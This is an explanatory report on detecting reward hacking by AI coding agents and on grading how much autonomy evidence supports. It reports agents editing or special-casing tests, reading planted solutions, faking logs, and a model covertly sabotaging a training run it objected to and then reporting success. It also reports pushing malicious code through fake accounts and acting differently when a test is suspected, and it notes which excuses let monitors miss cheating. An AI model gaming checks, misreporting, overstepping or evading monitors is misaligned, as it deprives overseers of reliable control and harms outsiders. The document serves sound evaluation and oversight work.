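BenchJack shows what an attacker could do, but an ordinary agent may not behave that way, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a test is sound. The engineers also have to close the same loopholes in the real system. If they lock the test files only for the evaluation, the agent will have more opportunities to cheat in the real system than it had during the test.

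### Planting a loophole

One way to catch an agent cheating is to leave it a shortcut and log any use of it. Roth and colleagues did this with the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They added an "admin" folder to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests for scoring the agent's work. A program logged each time the agent opened one of these files, so nobody had to interpret the transcript.

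They gave each agent one of several instructions. Three of the conditions were:

| Model | No instruction about cheating | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

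The increase for Gemini under the general warning could be chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs. The middle column is the most relevant to a company, which can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes it doesn't know about. If a test prompt names the planted folder, the test measures only whether the agent obeys that one rule.

Under the general warning, half of the first recorded hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents seem to have opened the files while looking around rather than as a last resort.

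The method misses every shortcut except the planted one, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. It can also be too strict, because it counts any access. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. A person should read the flagged runs to distinguish cases like this from concealed copying. Some cases remain unclear even with the log. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder, ran the files in it and then reasoned that the rule might forbid only reading them.

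A planted shortcut can also be in the data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build prediction models using data in which records from the same sources appeared in both the training set and the public test. An agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of learning a general rule. At the hotel, an agent asked to predict cancellations could look up whether returning guests had cancelled before, but its model would then fail on new guests. Across three tasks of this general kind and seven agents, the monitors classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

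### Setting an impossible task

If a task can't be done honestly, any pass is evidence of cheating. Zhong and colleagues created such tasks by altering tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. The hotel's engineers could do the same by changing the leap-year test to expect three nights while the specification still requires two. They would tell the agent that the specification takes priority and that it should stop and report any faulty test. An honest agent would then fail the test and explain why.

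The altered test also needs checking. Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test from SWE-bench on the original correct fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. In one group, 8.8% of the altered tests let one of them pass, so they discarded those tasks.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects but on only 2.9% of a similar set based on contest problems. Some agents edited the test. Others added special cases for it or made the program give a different answer the second time it received the same input. One redefined equality so that a comparison would always succeed.

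These results show how an agent behaves when it can't pass honestly. That situation may be rare in the company's work, so the results can't be converted into an everyday cheating rate. The method also misses shortcuts that agents take on tasks they could have solved. Some passes are less worrying than they look. Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a faulty test may be desirable, even when the instructions forbid it. Recent models cheat on 78% or more of the tasks, so ImpossibleBench also does little to distinguish between them.

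### Keeping some tests back

Held-out tests are the easiest of the four methods to add to existing work. *SpecBench* used them to measure how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. *EvilGenie* compared their results with people's judgments of the code to examine how well the tests identify gaming.

Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of the test cases for each contest problem, up to ten per problem. Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three used crude rules, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A company that treated every such failure as cheating would have been wrong in at least four of the 14 cases.

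The size of the gap helps to distinguish hacking from honest failures. In the honest cases, the program failed only one held-out test. *BAITBENCH* found a similar pattern. About 70% of the runs not classified as hacking did at least slightly worse on held-out data. For tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop was half a percentage point in those runs and 25 points in those classified as hacking. The monitors had seen these scores before classifying the runs, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm their judgments.

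Held-out tests can miss bad code. Three of Claude Code's crude solutions passed every test, visible and hidden, because the test cases were too similar. For the leap-year bug, the engineers should hold back tests for stays in other leap years, in ordinary years, and in 2100, not just for more dates in February 2024. Held-out tests also miss failed attempts to cheat, such as when Claude Code special-cased a few tests and still failed others.

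*EvilGenie* also tried flagging any change to the test files. This check is easy to run, but it can't detect a special case written into the program itself. It also raised false alarms when Gemini deleted the testing script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

### Having a model read the transcripts

A monitor can look for kinds of cheating that no test anticipates. In *EvilGenie*, the monitor was GPT-5, which read each problem and the agent's final code. On problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. It made four more errors, most of them debatable, on the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests. But the whole comparison contained only 12 gamed submissions, and people checked only some of the code that no detector had flagged.

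Monitors do much worse on larger programs. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating among runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on real software projects. In one missed case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated names for its database settings. The agent kept giving priority to an old name because the altered test required it. It justified this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

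CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives three models the full transcript, the score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages, and the system reports cases whose average rating is at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the models noticeably more reliable. CAISI began with monitors that flagged too much, had people review the results, and refined the instructions wherever the models disagreed.

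Agreement between monitors is reassuring but doesn't prove that they are right. In *BAITBENCH*, two monitors agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on the task where the data contained nothing to learn, one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%.

To test its monitor, the company can use runs that passed its impossible tasks as examples of cheating, and the engineers can write more examples by hand. The test needs a fair number of examples, because a monitor that catches 12 cheats out of 12 could still miss up to 22% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. People should also read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag.

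### Working out what a clean result proves

Suppose the agent completes n independent tasks from the random sample and nobody finds any cheating. If its true cheating rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, here 1%. If the agent handles 2,000 tasks a month, a clean result from 300 runs is therefore compatible with up to 20 gamed tasks a month.

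| Independent runs with no cheating | 95% upper bound | Gamed tasks a month, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

The true number could still be zero. Whether 20 a month would be tolerable depends on how much harm each could do. If the engineers find three cases in 300 runs, the sample rate is 1%, but the upper bound rises to 2.6%, or 51 a month.

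The calculation assumes that the engineers catch every case. If they catch only half, the bound from 300 clean runs doubles to about 2%, or 40 cases a month. The bound also applies only to the random sample, so adding results from the hard, planted or impossible tasks would invalidate it.

### Why repeated tasks count for less

A company with only 60 suitable tasks might run each one five times to reach 300 runs. These are weaker evidence than single runs of 300 different tasks, because an agent that behaves well on a task once is likely to do so again.

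Suppose the agent always cheats on the 2% of tasks that have a particular kind of loophole, and never on the others. A random sample of 300 tasks has only a 0.2% chance of including none of the tasks with the loophole (0.98³⁰⁰). A sample of 60 has a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰). Running each of those 60 tasks five times also gives 300 runs, but the chance stays at 30% because the repeats add no new tasks. If the agent instead had a 2% chance of cheating on every run, whatever the task, repeating tasks would detect cheating as well as adding new ones.

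Real agents are somewhere in between. A standard formula for the number of independent runs that the repeats are worth is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 runs, five per task and ρ = 0.5, the result is 100. The upper bound is then 3.0%, or 59 gamed tasks a month.

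Cheating seems to cluster by task. CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of its cybersecurity tasks. In *EvilGenie*, OpenAI's Codex special-cased the tests on four of the nine problems whose tests were faulty or too strict, but on only one of the other 145.

If the agent cheats in none of the runs, the engineers cannot estimate ρ, so the safest course is to count tasks instead of runs. If they run each of 60 tasks five times and find no cheating, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent would cheat at least once in five attempts on at most 4.9% of similar tasks.

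NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same task several times is good for measuring performance on the fixed set, but less useful for measuring performance on the wider population, which is what a company needs to know. Repeated runs also help to find intermittent cheating. An agent that cheats on a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of cheating at least once in five runs.

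Each run should also start with an empty memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so ten such games are much closer to one independent observation than to ten.

### Why the agent may behave differently at work

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on a mix of transcripts from evaluations and real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour.

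Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the paper found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured it.

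Recognising a test could also make an agent cheat more. It may conclude that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences, or guess that an answer is hidden nearby, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did while working on the Linux bug. So the company can't assume that the cheating rate it measures is too low, or correct that rate by a fixed amount.

An agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough to rule this out. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, but it may have recognised the test in others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations may make models behave more safely even when they don't mention being tested.

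The best precaution is to make the test look like ordinary work. Real, untidy bug reports are better than invented ones, and a planted file should look as though someone left it by accident. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a note in the folder described the contents as material for validating "benchmark tasks", which would have revealed the test to any agent that read it. A company can also use *EvalDetectBench*'s software to check how easily models distinguish its test from its real records.

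It should then have the same monitor and the same people review a random sample of the agent's real work. If they find much more cheating there than in the test, the test has missed something, whether or not the agent recognised that it was being tested.

A test can also go out of date when the work changes. Suppose the agent cheats on 0.5% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and one task in ten is hard. Its overall rate is 1.45%, or 29 of 2,000 tasks a month. If it does well and its managers give it harder work, so that four tasks in ten are hard, the rate rises to 4.3%, or 86 tasks a month, even though the agent hasn't changed. The engineers should therefore draw a new sample of tasks whenever the mix of work changes, and test again whenever the model is updated or the agent's tools, permissions or memory change.

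## How much autonomy the evidence supports

Published evidence alone supports little more than letting an agent finish its work and having a person review it before it takes effect. Cheating rates differ too much between models and tasks for a company to rely on someone else's figure. With good evidence from its own tasks, a company can reasonably review reversible work after it takes effect, or inspect only a sample. For irreversible actions, such as sending guests' card details to a stranger, no test of practical size is strong enough to replace a person's approval.

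### What each grade requires

Deciding how much autonomy to give an agent can require up to five things: the rate at which it cheats on the company's own tasks, a check it can't alter, a measurement of how often cheating is caught, a bound on the worst damage it could do, and a way to undo that damage.

| Grade | Cheating rate | Check the agent can't alter | Catch rate | Worst damage | Way to undo it |
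|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Useful but not essential | The approval step | The approver's, on planted bad requests | Limited by permissions, in case the approver slips | Backups |
| A person reviews work before it takes effect | A rough estimate | Tests run on a clean copy, and a locked review rule | The reviewers', on planted gamed fixes | Harm from one bad change that gets through | Restoring the old version |
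| A person reviews work afterwards | An upper bound | The same, plus records the agent can't edit | The automated checks', before release | Harm between release and review | A rehearsed withdrawal of the change |
| A person inspects a sample | An upper bound, renewed regularly | The same | The automated checks', on work known to contain cheating | Harm from a fault that lasts for months | A withdrawal that still works months later |

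A company that approves each of an agent's actions needs to know little about the agent, but it should check whether its approvers are paying attention. It could occasionally include a request that any attentive approver would refuse, and count how many of these requests are refused.

To test review before release, the engineers can plant special-cased fixes among the real ones. If reviewers catch all ten planted fixes, they could still be missing up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The agent's account must also not be able to change the review rule.

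When work goes live before anyone reads it, the damage depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose a billing fault could overcharge at most 100 guests a day by $150 each. Daily review would limit the loss to about $15,000, and weekly review to about $105,000. Those limits hold only if the engineers can withdraw the change and refund the guests, so they should rehearse both.

Inspecting a sample can show that the cheating rate has risen, but it can't catch faults outside the sample. The automated checks have to catch those, so their catch rate matters most at this grade.

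Reviewers also need records they can trust. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as critical to security. Agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the agents' written reasoning. But some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked command results, so the hotel should store its logs where the agent's account can't edit them.

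A safeguard with a high catch rate doesn't help if it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. The hotel could guard against this by sending a fix it knows to be gamed through its live system every week and checking that it sets off an alarm.

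### A worked decision

A simple formula helps to decide whether human review is worth its cost:

expected monthly loss = tasks × cheating rate × share not caught × cost per case.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the hotel's agent completes 2,000 tasks a month and games 1% of them, or 20. The automated checks miss 20% of the gamed tasks, so four get through. Each missed case costs $500 in refunds and repairs, for an expected loss of $2,000 a month.

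Having engineers review every task would cost $20,000 a month, or $10 a task. Even if they caught all four remaining cases, the hotel would save only $2,000. Full review would save money overall only if each missed case cost more than $5,000.

| Cheating rate | Gamed tasks a month | Missed by the checks | Expected loss at $500 a case | Cost per case above which full review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
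| 0.8% | 16 | 3.2 | $1,600 | $6,250 |
| 1% | 20 | 4 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 4.1% | 82 | 16.4 | $8,200 | About $1,220 |
| 10% | 200 | 40 | $20,000 | $500 |

The threshold depends heavily on the cheating rate, which is usually the least certain number. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. As the rate rises across that range, the threshold falls from about $4,170 to about $640. A cautious company would use the upper end of its own interval, which would still be about 1% after 300 test runs without any cheating.

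The hotel could also review only some of the tasks. Suppose a tenth of the 2,000 tasks are hard, and the agent games 10% of the hard tasks and 0.5% of the easy ones. The checks then miss four gamed tasks among the 200 hard ones and 1.8 among the 1,800 easy ones. At $10 a task, reviewing the hard tasks costs $2,000 and is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than $500. Reviewing the easy ones costs $18,000 and is worthwhile only if a missed case costs more than $10,000. Hard tasks probably take longer to review, but even at $30 each the threshold would be $1,500. So it makes sense to give the same agent more autonomy on some kinds of work than on others.

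### Where the formula fails

The average loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one missed case in 1,000 leads to a leak of guests' card details that costs the hotel $5 million. With four missed cases a month, a leak would happen about once in 21 years but would add $20,000 to the average monthly loss, enough on its own to pay for full review. Nobody could estimate a rate that low from a few hundred test runs, and the hotel might not survive the leak. The hotel should remove the agent's access to the card details instead of trying to estimate the odds of a leak.

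Some harm also falls on outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. A company can restore its own files from a backup, but it can't undo harm to outsiders that way.

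Failures can also cluster. An average of four missed cases a month could mean four every month, or none for eleven months and then 48 at once because the agent found a loophole that applied to a whole class of tasks. The second pattern is harder to repair, and the agent would look perfect for most of the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, and a misconfiguration had connected those evaluations to the open internet. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are much weaker evidence about the general rate than four unrelated incidents.

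Two safeguards can also miss the same gamed tasks. If the tests and the monitor each catch 80% of gamed tasks and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both, an average of 0.8 tasks out of the hotel's 20. If both miss the same well-disguised special cases, 20% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. The company therefore has to measure how many gamed tasks get past both.

Finally, the formula treats its inputs as fixed. A new model might game the same 1% of tasks but hide it better, so that the checks miss 60% of cases instead of 20%. The expected loss would then triple to $6,000.

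### Staged release in Utah

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, loosens supervision in steps. As Bruce reports, a doctor approves every acne prescription the AI system writes for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review its decisions after they are made, and after that they check a weekly sample. These stages correspond closely to the last three grades of autonomy.

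The pilot also limits the damage from a bad decision, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce agreement confines Nolla to the activities in its proposal, and all parties must sign a written approval for any change. The company is responsible for monitoring the system and must share data with the state, and it can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. Outside auditors can receive data with patients' identities removed. The state added two other pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

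The number of patients is modest, so even if the doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, the upper limit would be 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop the treatment, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

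If doctors read 20 decisions a week in the final stage, they would probably detect a steady error rate of 2% within a couple of months, but a sudden problem could affect many patients before the doctors noticed it.

A company that copies this design should also set limits on errors, because reaching the 100th task doesn't show that the agent did the tasks well. The hotel might decide in advance that one disguised failure in the first 300 fixes stops the agent from gaining more autonomy, however well it did on the rest.

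### Whether good conduct under review predicts conduct without it

Staged release assumes that an agent will keep behaving as it did under closer supervision. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since an agent that misunderstands leap years will do so with or without supervision. The assumption is much less safe for reward hacking. In the web dashboard experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped cheating when told that the test was back on.

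The agent's record under review can mislead even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the agent games 20 tasks in a month and the reviewers send back 18 of them. The hotel sees two faults in its live system and may conclude that the agent is ready for more freedom, but without the reviewers there would have been 20. The decision to loosen supervision should therefore rest on what the reviewers rejected.

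Review can also change how an agent misbehaves without stopping the misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to a planned training run. It reasoned that its colleagues would notice a cancelled job and restart it, so it secretly replaced a file instead. The run then finished normally without doing what the team had approved, and Gemini reported success. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file, Gemini admitted the change.

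Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in one run. This was sabotage over a disagreement, not reward hacking, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke it, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. But a reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would have approved a worthless run. Specific questions, such as whether the agent changed any test or wrote code for particular inputs, worked better and are easy to add to a release form. Agents don't always confess, so the answers can't replace an inspection.

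Developers face the same uncertainty about their own tests. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in further tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its March review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and noted some minor misconduct that the alignment tests had missed.

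The hotel can test the assumption. For a month, it could randomly assign 300 tasks to its usual visible review and 300 to a setup where the agent sees no sign of review, then have engineers inspect all 600 equally closely before release. If they found three gamed tasks in the first group and 12 in the second, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but three and six would be inconclusive. At $10 a task, the experiment would cost $6,000, much less than a month of full review.

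### When low risk means limited ability

An agent can be safe because it wouldn't try to cause harm or because it isn't able to. Both reasons justify the same level of autonomy today, but the second holds only until the agent becomes capable of causing harm.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from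 the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. Anthropic's argument also relies on its models having limited abilities. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the limitations it lists include the possibility that they do have them or that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

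METR's reviews of a related question show how such an argument can weaken. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and agreed largely because other evidence indicated that the model couldn't do research on its own in key fields. By November, METR still rated the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July as low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

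A model that poses little catastrophic risk may still game ordinary tasks often, which matters to customers. Anthropic observed that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. That judgment may well be right about catastrophes, but a hotel whose agent special-cases its tests could still end up with faulty software.

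An agent's limited ability can still be a sound reason to give it more freedom. If the hotel's agent has no route to the payment system and couldn't find one, its motives matter less. But the hotel should record this reason so that someone checks it again when the hotel switches to a more capable model.

### Safety cases

A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so a critic can challenge one step at a time instead of arguing over a general impression of safety.

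OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities emerge as models improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, introduces safety cases and requires a review before staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sealed environments without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

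The hotel could write a much smaller safety case for inspecting only a sample of its agent's routine fixes.

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent games at most 1% of these tasks | 300 randomly chosen tasks with no cheating | A new model or harder work |
| The checks miss at most 20% of gamed tasks | They caught all 14 planted cheats | A kind of cheat nobody had planted |
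| No single fault can cost more than $15,000 | The agent can't reach payments or guest records, and a separate program compares bills with bookings every day | A new tool or permission |
| Engineers can undo any change within a day | A successful rehearsal | A change to stored data that the rehearsal did not cover |

The second row is the weakest. The checks caught all 14 planted cheats, which puts the miss rate below about 19%, but only for cheats like those. The engineers who invented the cheats may also have designed the checks, so someone else should invent a second batch.

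People can oversell a safety case, just as an agent can oversell its work. In its May review, METR, an outside evaluator, went back to the data and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This was probably an innocent error.

Weak underlying science also limits what structure can add. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The hotel's claims are easier to test than a developer's because they concern one program and a loss the hotel can count.

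### What to ask a developer

A deployer can measure its agent's behaviour but can't see how the developer trained it. Before buying, it should ask:

- How often does this exact version cheat, on what tasks, and does the figure include failed attempts?
- Did the developer use the same monitor to train the model and to count its cheating?
- Did training penalise anything the model wrote in its reasoning?
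- Does the developer's safety argument depend on what the model can't do, and if so, which abilities would end it?
- Which safeguards run on this customer's traffic, and how does the developer confirm that they are running?
- Can the customer stay on one version until it has tested the next?

The second and third questions matter because a model may have a low cheating rate only because it has learned to avoid detection by the developer's monitor. An evasive answer should count against granting the model a high grade of autonomy, but not necessarily against buying it for supervised work.

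The strength of the evidence also depends on which outsiders examined the model, when they did so, how much they saw, and whether the developer could stop them publishing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their assessments should produce better evidence than a review based on the developer's own report. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues that repeated assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging misalignment risk than a single assessment of each model at release.

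### When to cut autonomy back

A company should decide in advance what will make it tighten supervision, because staff who have got used to the savings from lighter supervision may be reluctant to give them up. A model update, a new tool or a discovered hack should each trigger tighter supervision automatically.

After a model update, the cheating rate and the catch rate are both out of date, even if the new model scores better on every benchmark. Until the hotel has repeated its tests, it should go back to reviewing the agent's work before that work takes effect. Reviewing 300 tasks would cost about $3,000, and the agent completes that many in less than a week, so the interruption is tolerable.

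A new tool mainly affects the bound on the worst damage. If the hotel lets its agent send emails, the effects of a gamed task could reach guests, and the engineers can't unsend an email by withdrawing a code change. They can require approval for each email at first and leave the agent's other work as it is. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes similar triggers in OpenAI's framework, which needs an update if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

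A discovered hack calls for the widest response because it shows that at least one check has failed, perhaps for some time. The engineers should tighten review for every agent that uses the same model or shared notes, then search past work for the same trick, looking more widely than seems necessary. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

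After repairing the check, the engineers can replay the old cases to see whether it now catches them. OpenAI did this after a model misbehaved in internal use. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. A replay tests only known tricks, so the hotel would also need a fresh random sample before restoring the agent's autonomy.

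Tightening supervision takes time, and an agent can do a lot of damage while managers discuss it. OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The hotel doesn't need anything so elaborate, but the engineer on duty should be able to suspend the agent's account without asking anyone first.
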